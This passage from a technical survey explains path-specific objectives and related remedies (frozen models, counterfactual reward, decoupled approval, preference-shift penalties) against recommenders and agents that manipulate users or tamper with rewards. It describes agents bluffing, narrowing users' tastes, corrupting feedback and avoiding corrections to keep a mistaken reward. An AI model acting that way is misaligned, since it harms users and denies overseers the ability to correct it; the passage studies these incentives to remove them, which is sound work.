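Farquhar and colleagues turn this kind of effect into something an agent can maximise. (They credit a 2016 proposal by Taylor with an earlier version, mostly for decisions with one step.) Let a be the action under consideration and ā the default action. Let π be a policy that fills in the agent's later choices, and let Z_ā be the course the delicate state would take if the agent chose ā now and followed π afterwards. Averaged over chance, the score of a is

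E[U(a, Z_ā)] − E[U(ā)]

The first term is the expected total reward if the agent took action a while the delicate state followed the course Z_ā. The second is the expected total reward from the default action under ordinary conditions. Since the second term is the same for every a, the agent can drop it and maximise E[U(a, Z_ā)].

To calculate the score in a simulation:

1. Start from the present state, simulate the default action followed by π, and record the delicate state at every later step.
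2. Go back to the same starting point, with the same random background, and simulate action a followed by π.
3. Wherever a function in the second simulation needs the delicate state as an input, supply the recorded one. Let everything else respond to a.
4. Add up the rewards.

The agent scores every available action this way and takes the one with the highest score. At the next step, it starts again from the actual state of the world.

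An agent scored this way still has strong reason to learn a user's preferences and serve them, because they determine which items the user will click, but it gets no credit for changing them. The default can be a single action, a whole policy or an assumed course of preferences, and the choice of default affects the scores.

### Why no incentive remains

To prove that the objective removes the instrumental control incentive, Farquhar and colleagues delete arrows from the diagram of the full problem. From the present step onwards, they delete every arrow from an action or a robust state to the next delicate state. They include the arrows from robust states because an agent could otherwise influence the user indirectly. For example, a recommendation might bring someone back to the platform more often, and the extra visits might change their taste. They keep the arrows from preferences to the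 robust state and to the reward.

After these deletions, no directed path leads from the present action to any later delicate state. Under Everitt and colleagues' graphical test, the agent therefore has no instrumental control incentive over those states in the reduced diagram.

The last step of the proof applies this result to the real world, where the deleted arrows still exist. By Pearl's definition, the effect along the remaining arrows equals the total effect in a modified model, in which every function that takes the delicate state as an input receives Z_ā instead. An agent that maximises the path-specific objective in the real world therefore makes the same choices as an ordinary reward-maximiser in the modified model. It also has the same incentives as it would in that model, where it cannot affect the delicate state.

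The proof depends on several assumptions. The graphical test applies to a diagram with one decision, so the agent needs a policy π for its later choices. Farquhar and colleagues use the policy the agent currently expects to follow. If the agent predicts its later choices poorly, it will misjudge the ordinary consequences of its current action, but this error does not restore the deleted path.

The baseline must also not depend on anything the present action affects. Suppose a designer used the user's clicks after the recommendation to estimate "what this user would have been like". The recommendation influences those clicks, so it would influence the baseline too, and the feed could again score higher by changing the user.

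The diagram also has to be right, and the designer has to mark the right variable as delicate. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) describes a user who prefers either comedy or drama, and a recommender that knows the user's preference and can show comedy, drama or "addictive" content. The user watches anything that matches their preference, and watches addictive content whatever their preference is, so matching the preference and always showing addictive content earn the same reward. If the designer marks the preference as delicate, the two policies still have equal path-specific scores, because addictive content gets people to watch without changing what they prefer. The objective fails to discourage the flattering therapist chatbot from the earlier experiments for the same reason.

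Even with a correct diagram, ordinary experiments on users cannot in general measure these effects over more than one step, so the designer needs a simulation or further assumptions.

### The two-step example again

In the two-step example, the natural default is the balanced item, which leaves the user's taste varied. The feed's fixed rule then picks the balanced item second, and the user clicks it with probability 0.6. These two facts go into the calculation whichever item the feed is considering for the first step:

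- Balanced first: 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2.
- Hook first: 0.4 + 0.6 = 1.0.

The feed now shows the balanced item first, whereas the hook scored higher under the ordinary objective, 1.3 to 1.2. The path-specific objective still counts what the hook loses at the first step, but not what it gains at the second step by narrowing the user's taste.

The scores stay at 1.2 and 1.0 no matter how profitable a narrow user would be, because the probability that such a user clicks the hook no longer enters the calculation.

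These are also the totals in Kasirzadeh and Evans's comparison world, where recommendations have no effect on later preferences. The path-specific feed makes the same choice in both worlds, so it does not exploit user tampering. It also does not require training a second recommender on users who cannot change. The totals agree because the balanced item does not change the user's taste. If the default action did change users, the baseline would no longer match a world without influence.

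The feed now collects 1.2 real clicks, compared with the 1.3 that tampering would have brought. A company comparing the two systems by engagement would therefore rate the safer one slightly worse.

### The person on the short path

Farquhar and colleagues illustrate the objective with an agent that wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path earns a reward of 1 because the ice cream has mostly melted by the time the agent arrives. The short path would earn 10, but a person is blocking it, so trying to take it achieves nothing. The agent can also push the person into the river, which earns nothing in itself but opens the short path. The person's position, on the path or in the river, is the delicate state.

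An ordinary agent barges and then takes the short path, for a total of 10. A penalty of 11 for barging would fix this by lowering the total to −1, which would make the long path better. But the method is meant for cases where nobody can write such a penalty, so Farquhar and colleagues withhold it from the agent and use it only to judge the result.

The path-specific agent's objective fixes the person's position as of the moment the agent chooses. At the start, the person is on the path. The calculation therefore keeps the person there even if the agent barges, so the short path stays worthless and the agent takes the long one.

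They also tested an agent that takes a random action one time in ten, as agents often do while they are learning. It sometimes barges by accident:

| Agent | What it does | Reward earned | Path-specific score | Reward if barging costs 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Barges, then takes the short path | 10 | not applicable | −1 |
| Path-specific, no random actions | Takes the long path | 1 | 1 | 1 |
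| Path-specific, some random actions | Takes the long path, or the short one if the person is already in the river | 1.43 | 1 | 0.9 |

The third agent changes its plan after an accident because it recalculates its scores at each step. Once the person is in the river, the calculation assumes they stay there, and the short path is worth 10. Farquhar and colleagues consider this desirable in many cases, and it is desirable here on the hidden yardstick, because after an accidental barge the short path brings the total to −1, whereas the long path would leave it at −10. Recalculating would also lead the feed in the two-step example to show the hook to a user whose taste had narrowed independently of the feed.

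It is uncomfortable to see an agent benefit from accidentally knocking a person into a river. The payoffs also contain a tie. In the path-specific calculation, barging moves nobody, so an agent that barged first and then took the long path would still score 1, the same as an agent that set off at once. Any penalty for delay, such as the ice cream melting, would break the tie, but the agent would then refrain from barging only because it wastes time. Under this objective, the agent gains nothing from moving the person, but it also has no reason to avoid getting them wet.

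In *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023) trained agents with the same method in two small games where the delicate variable is another player's decision. In the first game, a signaller is strong nine times out of ten and otherwise weak. Its opponent wants to attack only a weak signaller, but can see only whether the signaller defends or retreats. The signaller earns 2 if the opponent does not attack, and 1 for doing what suits its type, which is to defend if strong and retreat if weak. Under the ordinary objective, a weak signaller learns to bluff by defending. The opponent takes it for strong and does not attack, so the signaller earns 2. If it retreated, the opponent would attack and the signaller would earn only 1.

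Sahbane and colleagues deleted the arrow from the signaller's choice to the opponent's, filled in the opponent's decisions so that they no longer depended on that choice, and trained the signaller in the altered game. In that game a bluff could not prevent an attack, so a weak signaller did better to retreat and learned to be honest. In the second game, the signaller could earn reward only by influencing the other player, and it learned nothing. Both games last a single step and are easy to solve by hand, so the results confirm that the procedure does what the theory predicts but don't show whether it would work in anything larger.

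### What such an agent intends

Farquhar and colleagues say their objective can be interpreted as creating an agent that does not intend to affect the delicate state. They take the notion of intention from *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, 2018). Roughly, an agent intends to affect something by an action if it would have no reason to prefer that action were the effect going to happen anyway.

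In one of Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's examples, Louis plants a bomb to kill his cousin Rufus and secure an inheritance. The bomb will also kill Sibella, who is having lunch with Rufus. Louis would not plant the bomb if Rufus were going to die anyway, but he would still plant it if Sibella were going to die anyway. He therefore intends to kill Rufus but not Sibella.

The formal definition compares the action with a set of alternatives. The agent intends to affect a group of variables if fixing them at the values the action would give them makes some alternative at least as good as the action, and if fixing any smaller group would not. The definition uses a group because an agent may have more than one motive. If Louis wanted both deaths, and either alone was enough reason to act, he would still act if only one of them were guaranteed.

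The same test applies to the ordinary two-step feed, which shows the hook first for an expected 1.3 clicks. Suppose the user's taste were going to narrow whatever the feed did. Showing the balanced item first would then bring an expected 0.6 + 0.9 = 1.5 clicks, and the feed would have no reason to show the hook. By this definition, the feed intends to affect the user's taste. Under the path-specific objective, the taste that results from the feed's action does not affect the score. Guaranteeing that taste could not raise another item's score, so the feed cannot intend it.

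Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's account of intention could count an agent as intending something it has no power over, such as a user falling asleep with the video still running. Ward and colleagues revised the account and proved that, under their definition, an agent can intend an outcome only if a path runs from its decision through that outcome to its reward. The same condition applies to an instrumental control incentive, so removing the path rules out both. An agent can still have the incentive without the intention, because intention concerns its reasons for a choice, whereas the incentive concerns whether control over the variable would matter to it. For example, when a narrow user clicks the hook with probability 0.7, the ordinary feed has an incentive to control the user's taste, but it shows the balanced item to get the first click and does not intend any effect on the taste.

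None of this requires the system to have a mind. Ward and colleagues also define intention by behaviour alone. If a system acts differently once an outcome is guaranteed, it had intended to bring that outcome about. When a user who suspected a heart attack asked whether to chew some aspirin, GPT-4 told them to call for help. When the message added that an ambulance was already on its way, GPT-4 recommended the aspirin. By this test, it had intended to get the user an ambulance. But the test can give the wrong answer. GPT-4 translated instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. Applied naively, the test implies that GPT-4 had translated the instructions in order to teach the user.

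What an agent intends also depends on which variables the model uses. In one version of the trolley problem, a person can divert a runaway trolley onto a loop of track, where it will hit a man and stop before it reaches five others. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition implies that the person intends the man's death if a single variable covers both the collision and the death, but intends only the collision if each has its own variable. The claim that a recommender does not intend to change its users depends on the choice of variables in the same way. If a designer marks only "political views" as delicate, the recommender may still intend to make people angry.

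The appeal to intention also recalls the doctrine of double effect, an ethical principle that can permit causing a harm if one intends it neither as an end nor as a means. But the doctrine also requires that the good effects outweigh the bad ones. The path-specific objective has no such requirement, because it does not count harm to the delicate state at all.

A path-specific objective can still favor an action that influences the user, which is the main difference between it and a rule against influencing users. Suppose the two-step feed also has a popular clip, which a user with varied taste clicks with probability 0.7 and which narrows taste just as the hook does. The clip's path-specific score is 0.7 + 0.6 = 1.3, higher than the balanced item's 1.2, so the feed shows the clip and the user's taste narrows. The feed would have shown the same clip to someone whose taste could not change,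 so the narrowing is not why it shows the clip. A rule against influence would have forbidden the clip anyway.

The objective also does not reward keeping preferences constant. Suppose a user spends a weekend with a friend and comes home keen on cooking. A feed rewarded for keeping people as they were would have an incentive to steer this user back to their old interests. A path-specific feed takes the new interest as its starting point and recommends recipes.

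## Choosing the baseline: what the user would have been like

Nobody can observe the preferences that a path-specific score assumes, so the designer has to supply them. Farquhar and colleagues suggest three ways to do this.

### Simulation, drift or a frozen user

Let s and z be the robust and delicate state at the moment of choice. The designer needs a value z̄ for the user's preferences n steps later:

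| Baseline | Inserted preferences | What the designer needs |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | z̄ drawn from p_π̄(Z_n given s, z) | A trusted default policy π̄, and a simulation of how users respond to it |
| Drift | z̄ drawn from p̂(Z_n given s, z) | A rule for how preferences develop by themselves |
| Fixed | z̄ = z | A record of the user's preferences now |

The *policy baseline* simulates what would happen from now on if the system followed a default policy, such as showing posts in chronological order. Farquhar and colleagues consider it the most principled of the three. It is misleading when the default policy itself changes users. If the default is the platform's current feed, and that feed narrows users' tastes, the baseline user will have narrow tastes. Recommending nothing isn't neutral either, since a user with an empty feed may go to another platform and acquire new tastes.

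The *drift baseline* leaves out the system and estimates how the user's preferences would change by applying a rule directly to them. This works if the designer knows how preferences tend to develop. But the obvious source for such a rule is the platform's logs, which record people using a recommender. A rule fitted to those logs would include the recommender's past influence as if it were natural development.

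The *fixed baseline* assumes that the user's present preferences continue. It is the easiest option to implement and is reasonable where preferences change little, but it is inaccurate for people whose preferences would soon change anyway. For example, it assumes that someone planning a wedding will still want to see venues a year after the ceremony.

Farquhar and colleagues tested all three baselines in a simulated recommender with ten types of user and ten types of article, where users grow more interested in whatever they see. For the policy baseline, the default policy recommended articles at random. The drift rule slightly strengthened each user's favourite interest at every step, and the fixed baseline kept users' starting preferences. All three slowed the change in preferences by similar amounts compared with ordinary training, though the policy baseline did marginally better. None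 meaningfully reduced accuracy, and each added less than 15 per cent to training time. The results may be similar partly because preferences in the simulation move only a little at each step, so the three baselines probably inserted much the same values.

### A licence bought in advance

The choice of baseline doesn't change the feed's decision in the two-step example. If the default user has narrow taste, the feed's fixed rule picks the hook for the second step, and the user clicks it with probability 0.9 whichever item came first. The balanced item then scores 1.5 and the hook 1.3, so the feed still chooses the balanced item.

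Now suppose the feed has to license the second item in advance, at the same time as it shows the first. If the default user has varied taste, balanced content is the better purchase, with 0.6 expected clicks against 0.4. If the default is a user whose taste today's system has already narrowed, the hook is better, with 0.9 against 0.3. Adding the click on the first item, which the feed shows to a user who really does have varied taste, gives these totals:

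| First item, licensed item | Score if the default user is varied | Score if the default user is narrow | Clicks the feed would really get |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced, balanced | 1.2 | 0.9 | 1.2 |
| Balanced, hook | 1.0 | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| Hook, balanced | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Hook, hook | 0.8 | 1.3 | 1.3 |

Under either default, showing the hook first lowers the score by exactly 0.2, so the feed never gains by narrowing the user's taste, and the proof about incentives holds for both baselines. But the narrow default leads the feed to show the balanced item first and license the hook, for a score of 1.5. The hook suits a user with narrow taste, but showing the balanced item first keeps the real user's taste varied. The feed therefore gets 1.0 clicks at the second step, fewer than if it had licensed balanced content. Showing the hook at that step then narrows the user's taste after all.

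A drift baseline falls in between. If the rule implies that a share q of varied users will have narrow taste by the second step, the balanced licence scores 0.6 − 0.3q and the hook licence scores 0.4 + 0.5q. The hook licence scores higher once q exceeds a quarter, so a designer who estimates the drift at 30 per cent when it is really 20 per cent will buy the hook licence when the balanced one is better.

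### Keeping the action out of the baseline

A wrong baseline can produce poor recommendations, but letting the baseline depend on the action restores the incentive to influence the user. At the extreme, the inserted preferences are the ones the user will actually have, which Farquhar and colleagues point out is the ordinary reinforcement learning objective.

If the baseline depends even partly on the user's real taste, part of the incentive returns. In the original two-step feed, with no licence, suppose the calculation should use the taste the balanced item would have left, but with probability w it uses the user's real taste instead, perhaps because the designer estimated the baseline from a survey that some users answered late. The hook then scores 0.4 + 0.6(1 − w) + 0.9w, or 1.0 + 0.3w, while the balanced item still scores 1.2. The feed has an incentive to influence the user's taste whenever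 w is above zero, and it chooses the hook once w exceeds two thirds.

It is also not enough for the baseline to be independent of the action on average. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of an agent about to play chess. A coin toss decides whether it plays white or black, and it earns a point if its own side wins. Before the toss, the agent can flip a switch so that it earns the point if the other side wins. Either way, it has an even chance of being rewarded for a white victory, but it will flip the switch because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

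Armstrong and colleagues call a process for learning a reward function *unriggable* if the agent's behaviour cannot change the reward function it should expect to end up with. The process is *uninfluenceable*, a stronger condition, if facts about the environment determine the reward function and the agent can only discover it. The chess agent's process is unriggable but not uninfluenceable. A baseline with the right overall proportion of narrow users would have the same flaw if the feed could affect which users the baseline counted as narrow.

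A baseline can use information from before the action, and the formulas for all three baselines do. Farquhar and colleagues add the condition that the inserted value should not depend on the policy the agent is currently learning. Standard proofs that training converges assume a fixed target, but a baseline that depended on the current policy would change whenever the policy did.

### Scoring the future by the present

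Several earlier proposals are path-specific objectives with a particular delicate state and baseline. The simplest is the frozen preference model, which Everitt and colleagues suggest for a recommender that chooses posts. The designer trains a separate model of the user's original preferences and rewards the recommender for the clicks this model predicts instead of the clicks it actually gets. In the licensing example, a model of the varied user would give the hook a value of 0.4 however much the real user had come to like it.

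The model must predict what the original user would click. In ordinary logs, earlier posts have already influenced the people clicking, so a model trained on those logs would build that influence into the reward. Everitt and colleagues suggest training the model to predict how many clicks each post would get if it were offered on its own.

*Current-reward-function optimisation* applies the same idea to reward tampering. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) explains it with a robot that pushes rocks and diamonds around a grid. The user wants diamonds in the goal area, but the robot's reward function initially rewards rocks instead. If the robot passes the user, the user corrects the function. The robot can also change the function by stepping on certain tiles. An ordinary agent uses the tiles to make the function reward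 both rocks and diamonds, then collects both.

The remedy is for the agent to judge all future states by its current reward function. Let S_t be the state at time t and Θ_t the reward function's settings at that time. An ordinary agent maximises the sum of R(S_t; Θ_t), whereas this agent, choosing at time k, maximises the sum of R(S_t; Θ_k). Changing later settings therefore does not make any state more valuable under Θ_k.

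The robot's next move depends on how it predicts its own later behaviour. If it expects a corrected reward function to make it collect diamonds, it will avoid the user, because its current reward function gives diamonds no value. It then keeps the mistaken reward function and gathers rocks. If it plans as though it would pursue its current reward to the end, it has no reason to avoid the correction or to touch the tiles, so it gets corrected and gathers diamonds, as the user intended. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues note that avoiding changes to the reward function can also be useful, because it protects a good reward function from accidents.

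The difference also matters for recommenders. If a feed scored all its recommendations by the user's current taste, but planned on the assumption that later ones would follow the user's taste at that time, it would score higher by keeping that taste from changing. The general path-specific objective avoids this because it uses the inserted preferences to simulate the agent's later choices as well as to compute the reward.

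### Asking what a default agent would have learned

The robot in the grid can also use a policy baseline. In the *counterfactual reward* proposal, it pursues the reward function it would have had if it had followed a fixed safe policy from the start. Suppose the safe policy is to go to the user and stay there. If the robot has learned how the user makes corrections, it can work out that under this policy the reward function would have rewarded it for collecting diamonds, so it collects diamonds.

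Unlike a robot that scores everything by its present function, this robot can plan for corrections it expects. But it may ignore a real correction if the user would not have made it under the safe policy. Farquhar and colleagues reduce this problem by restarting the baseline from the actual situation at each decision.

Armstrong and colleagues show that the same construction makes any process of learning a reward function uninfluenceable. In their example, an agent that has to maximise whatever reward is written in an envelope an hour from now can write the message itself. If it instead has to maximise what the envelope would have contained had nobody switched the agent on, writing a message achieves nothing.

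Formally, let μ be a possible environment, π the default policy, h a history of actions and observations, and R a reward function. The probability that R is the right reward function in μ is

Σ_h P(h given π, μ) × P(R given h)

For each environment μ, the agent works out which histories the default policy could produce and which reward function it would have learned from each. Its own behaviour does not affect this calculation, so although the agent can learn about μ by observing the world, it cannot change what the default policy would have led to.

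Their experiment has an agent that asks its parents which career to pursue. North of its starting point is money, worth 10 to a banker. South is a stethoscope, worth 1 to a doctor. Each move costs 0.1. The father stands one square to the west and the mother two squares to the east. The ordinary agent adopts whatever the first parent it asks tells it, and counts each career as half right if it asks nobody. The counterfactual agent's default policy is to walk to the mother, so what she would say is the correct answer. The rewards below are measured by that standard:

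| What the parents would say | Ordinary agent | Reward | Counterfactual agent | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother banker, father doctor (known in advance) | Asks the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | Takes the money at once | 9.9 |
| Both doctor (known in advance) | Asks nobody and takes the money | −0.1 | Takes the stethoscope at once | 0.9 |
| All four combinations equally likely | Asks the father, who is nearer, and obeys | 2.45 | Asks the mother and obeys | 5.0 |

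In the second row, the ordinary agent knows what it would hear and avoids asking so that the money will still count, whereas the counterfactual agent has no such reason to avoid asking.

The results also depend on the designer's choice of the mother. If the default policy had been to walk to the father, his answer would have been the standard, and the ordinary agent in the last row would have earned 5.2. The experiment doesn't show which parent knows best. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that uninfluenceable learning requires designers to decide a great deal in advance, because a process that people can modify while the agent is running will almost certainly be riggable.

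### Taking the agent's own behaviour as the default

A designer with no trusted default policy might use the policy the agent is learning as the baseline. *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) does this for agents that learn from a supervisor's approval. The concern is with cases such as a personal assistant that regularly asks whether its user is satisfied and learns to make the user easier to satisfy.

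At each step their agent draws two actions independently from its current policy. It carries out one, asks the supervisor about the other, and learns only from the answer. If the action it carries out corrupts the feedback, the corruption affects the score of whichever action it happened to ask about.

Suppose tampering deserves an approval of 0 but adds 5 to any feedback that follows, while an honest action deserves 1. An ordinary agent gets 5 for tampering and 1 for honesty, so it learns to tamper. If an agent with decoupled approval currently picks each action half the time, tampering adds an average of 2.5 to the feedback on each action. Tampering then gets 2.5 and honesty gets 3.5, the same difference of 1 as without corruption.

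Uesato and colleagues prove that this holds generally for the expected update in policy-gradient training, a method that makes an action more or less likely in proportion to its feedback. In a 3D environment built for studying tampering, standard algorithms learned to tamper, but the decoupled agents did not. The supervisor has to consider long-term consequences when giving approval, because the agent is trained to optimize only its next answer.

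The proof assumes that tampering shifts the feedback on all actions by the same amount. That holds if a user becomes more generous with ratings in general, but not if their taste changes, because the hook makes people like the hook more and balanced content less. Suppose each new user starts with varied taste, a share p of them see the hook, and the feed then collects feedback on an item drawn independently of the one shown. If we use the click probabilities as approval, the hook's average approval is 0.4 + 0.5p and the balanced item's is 0.6 − 0.3p. These are the same formulas as for the drift baseline, but here the feed itself causes the drift. If the feed starts by showing the hook to more than a quarter of users, training favours the hook, more users see it, and its approval rises further. Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that many realistic forms of corruption fall outside their assumption.

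Taylor (2016), in *Maximizing a Quantity While Ignoring Effect Through Some Channel*, defines a good policy partly by its consistency with the agent's own behaviour. Let B be the channel to ignore and C the outcome. To test a policy d against an alternative d′, we sample B as it would turn out if the agent followed d, then sample C as it would turn out if the agent followed d′ with B held at that value. We accept d if no alternative scores higher in this test.

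This rule prevents the mistake in the licensing example, because only balanced content at both steps satisfies it. Showing the balanced item and licensing the hook fails because it leaves the user's taste varied, and the feed would do better to license balanced content for a varied user. Showing and licensing the hook does produce a user with narrow taste, but it also fails, because if the user's taste were going to be narrow at the second step anyway, the feed would do better to show the balanced item first.

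In the approval example, by contrast, two policies pass, showing the hook to everyone and showing it to nobody, because everyone prefers the hook in the first case and nobody does in the second. In other cases no single action passes. One reader of Taylor's post described an agent that picks 0 or 1 and earns a point if an opponent, who sees the choice first, picks the other number. The opponent always copies the agent, so the agent never earns a point. But if the agent always picks 0, the rule treats the opponent's choice as fixed at 0, so picking 1 appears to earn a point. Only choosing at random passes, and the rule gives it a score of one half even though the agent will still earn nothing.

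Taylor's rule can also throw away useful information. Another reply to the post describes an agent that sees a coin land and then makes either a paperclip or a staple. Someone later presses a button if the coin landed heads. Paperclips are valuable only if the button is pressed, and staples only if it isn't, so the agent should make a paperclip on heads and a staple on tails. But the rule draws the button press independently of the coin the agent saw, so the agent always makes whichever product is worth more. A feed with this defect would plan for an average user even after the user had searched for baby clothes. Farquhar and colleagues' formulas start from the state at the moment of choice, so they would take the search into account. *A brief note on factoring out certain variables* replies to Taylor with a different rule, which makes the channel artificially independent of the agent's action.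 That rule needs an assumed probability distribution, much as a drift baseline does.

### Whether the remedies for reward tampering work for users

Kasirzadeh and Evans doubt that remedies for reward tampering would work against user tampering. Their doubts concern three of the agents that Everitt, Hutter and colleagues analyse, which are an agent that preserves its present reward function, a counterfactual agent, and an agent that treats the user's feedback as evidence about a hidden, unchanging reward function. The proofs for all three assume that the hidden quantity the agent tries to serve does not affect what happens next in the environment. This is plausible in the grid, where the user's wish for diamonds does not change where the diamonds are, but it is false for a recommender, because what people want affects the click records it needs to learn from.

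Kasirzadeh and Evans think a frozen model is more promising because it doesn't need this assumption. This may be too generous, because the proof by Everitt, Hutter and colleagues for the corresponding agent still assumes that the reward function is *private*, meaning that it cannot directly affect the state. If a user's preferences take the place of the reward function, they are not private.

Suppose that a user with varied taste comes back for a second item half the time, and a user with narrow taste always does. A frozen model of the varied user assigns a value of 0.6 to the balanced item and 0.4 to the hook, so the feed will show the balanced item second. Showing the balanced item first as well gives an expected total of 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.9. Showing the hook first narrows the user's taste and gives 0.4 + 1 × 0.6 = 1.0. The feed therefore shows the hook first, because its objective counts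 the extra visit even though it excludes the extra clicks on the hook.

Farquhar and colleagues' general objective removes this incentive because it uses the default preferences to calculate return visits as well as clicks. The chance that the user comes back is then one half whatever the feed shows, so the hook scores 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.7, which is less than the balanced item's 0.9. On this point, the objection applies only to the earlier proofs.

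Kasirzadeh and Evans also object that a frozen model goes out of date. If a user becomes interested in politics independently of the platform, a recommender that relies on an old model will keep showing them very little about it. This problem is serious if the designer never updates the model, but smaller for a fixed baseline that the system updates at every decision, which goes out of date only within a plan, as when the feed licenses a year of content.

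Updating the baseline also means accepting any change the feed itself caused, just as the agent in the ice cream example used its accidental barge. The feed still has no incentive to cause such changes, as long as it plans as if today's preferences would last. The incentive returns if the feed looks ahead to the next update and counts the clicks it will get afterwards.

A policy or drift baseline could also let the user's interests grow within a plan, but it would need a model of how they grow. Kasirzadeh and Evans regard this as the unsolved part of the problem, because nobody knows well enough how preferences shift independently of what people see, or how to tell those shifts from ones a recommender has induced. They credit some progress on estimating natural shifts to Carroll and others, who penalise a recommender for departing from them. In Kasirzadeh and Evans's own example, the recommender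 learns of the user's interest in politics because it occasionally recommends a political article and the user clicks it, but a user whose interest began with one of those articles would produce the same record.

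## Two other remedies: penalising preference change and shortening the planning horizon

A path-specific objective leaves out the reward that a system gains by changing its users. A designer could instead count that reward and penalise the system for the change. The designer could also train the system on immediate reward alone, so that it gains nothing by changing users to get more reward later.

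### Predicting how a recommender would change people

A designer who wants to penalise changes in users' preferences must first estimate those changes. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) propose doing this before a recommender goes live, using logs from earlier recommenders. The logs record the list of items each user saw and the item they picked, but not the user's preferences.

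To infer preferences from picks, Carroll and colleagues assume a *choice model*, a fixed rule for how people choose given what they want. They represent a user's preferences as a vector u and each item as a vector x. The item's value to the user is the dot product u·x, which is largest when the vectors point the same way. The probability that the user picks an item is proportional to e^(βu·x), adjusted for how common such items are in the list. The number β sets how consistently the user picks the items they value most. Some such assumption is hard to avoid, because someone who picks many kinds of item may have broad taste or may just choose carelessly.

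A neural network then learns how preferences change. It takes a user's history as input and outputs a probability distribution over the user's next preferences. The choice model uses that distribution to predict the next pick, and training adjusts the network until the predictions fit the picks in the logs. The training data doesn't include preferences, but to predict picks well, the network has to capture how the items people see affect what they want later.

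To predict what a new recommender would do to a user:

1. Give the network the user's history, and obtain a distribution over their next preferences.
2. Have the new recommender produce a list, and simulate the user's pick.
3. Add the list and the pick to the history as if they had happened, and return to the first step.
4. Run many such futures and average them.

These predictions start from people whom earlier recommenders have already influenced. Carroll and colleagues therefore describe a second version, which infers a user's preferences at first contact from their later behaviour and simulates a different recommender from there. In both versions, the network must make predictions about lists unlike those in its training data. Carroll and colleagues hope logs from many different recommenders will be varied enough for this.

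### Charging for departures from a safe course

Carroll and colleagues identify some ways preferences could develop that they are willing to trust, call them "safe shifts", and treat departures from them as suspect, without trying to say which preferences are good. The cruder of their two proposals is that preferences stay as they were at the start. The other is the "natural" course, ideally the one a user's preferences would take if the user could see all existing content and had full control over how those preferences developed. Nobody can collect data on such a user, so they substitute the preferences a user would develop with a recommender that picks items at random.

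Let u_t be the user's preferences at step t under the recommender, ū_t the preferences on the safe course, and x_t the item the user picks. The distance between the two courses is

D = Σ_t E[x_t·u_t − x_t·ū_t]

Suppose all arrows have length one, and a recommender has moved a user from a direction of 130° to one of 80°. The user now picks an item at 80°. The item is worth 1 under their current preferences and cos 50°, or about 0.64, under their earlier ones, so this step adds 0.36 to the distance.

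Subtracting a multiple of each distance from the user's engagement, and then rescaling, gives the objective for training. At each step, the recommender earns

x_t·u_t + ν₁(x_t·u_0) + ν₂(x_t·u_t^rnd)

where u_0 stands for the initial preferences, u_t^rnd for the natural ones, and ν₁ and ν₂ for the weights on them. The score therefore values the user's actual pick by three standards. In the experiments all three have equal weight.

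### The results in simulation

Carroll and colleagues tested the method on simulated users, because nobody can observe a real person's preferences directly to check an estimate. The users' preferences are directions on a circle and start close to 130°. A user comes to expect more of what they have been shown, and drifts towards preferences that such content would satisfy. In two regions of the circle, users choose more consistently than they do nearby, so a recommender can get more engagement from them there. Russell's worry about predictable users is therefore true by construction in this simulation.

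The network learned from 7,500 histories of ten steps each. It estimated preferences almost as well as a calculation that used the true rules of the simulation, and it still did well when its choice model was somewhat wrong. Carroll and colleagues then compared four recommenders, which in this first test could train on the simulated users directly:

| Recommender | Value of picks by actual preferences (engagement) | By initial preferences | By natural preferences | Sum |
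|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-step, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Long-horizon, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| One-step, with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Long-horizon, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

Without a penalty, the long-horizon recommender gathered users into one region of the circle, where they were highly engaged with items that would have been worth nothing to them at the start. The one-step recommender moved users the same way, but less. With the penalty, the long-horizon recommender kept preferences much closer to both safe courses.

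As expected, this recommender has the highest sum, since it was trained on the sum. Its engagement is about 30 per cent lower (5.28 against 7.49), a larger drop than Carroll and colleagues suggest when they call it "slightly lower". A company that already used the one-step recommender would lose only about 8 per cent of its engagement by switching to this one.

A real platform would have to train and test its recommender on the network's simulated people. When Carroll and colleagues did this, the penalised recommender still achieved a true sum of 15.52, against 3.36 without the penalty. But the network estimated the unpenalised recommender's sum at 7.17, more than twice its true value. Its estimates still ranked the penalised recommenders above the others, but they were least accurate for the unpenalised recommender, which was the most important one to flag. Carroll and colleagues also chose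 this setting because a long-horizon recommender would act on its incentive there, and they acknowledge that not every real setting will be like that.

### A budget for influence

A designer could also set a limit on influence instead of a price. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, propose this as one of several constraints on systems that shape what people want. Let θ_t be a person's preferences at step t, π the policy under consideration, π₀ a baseline policy, and d a measure of distance. The influence at step t is

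Δ(t) = d(E_π[θ_t], E_π₀[θ_t])

and a policy is admissible only if

Σ_t Δ(t) ≤ B and Δ(t) ≤ δ_max for every t

B is the total budget, and δ_max is the most influence allowed at any one step. In the formula, δ_max limits the gap between the two averages, not how quickly that gap grows, although Kanwal and Tran describe it as a limit on speed.

The proposal includes no experiments and leaves the distance, both limits and the baseline for others to choose. Kanwal and Tran suggest that the baseline should depend on the setting. For a teaching system, it might be the influence of a human tutor. They also concede that a baseline of no intervention works badly for some people, such as those whose preferences are already changing in harmful ways because of addiction.

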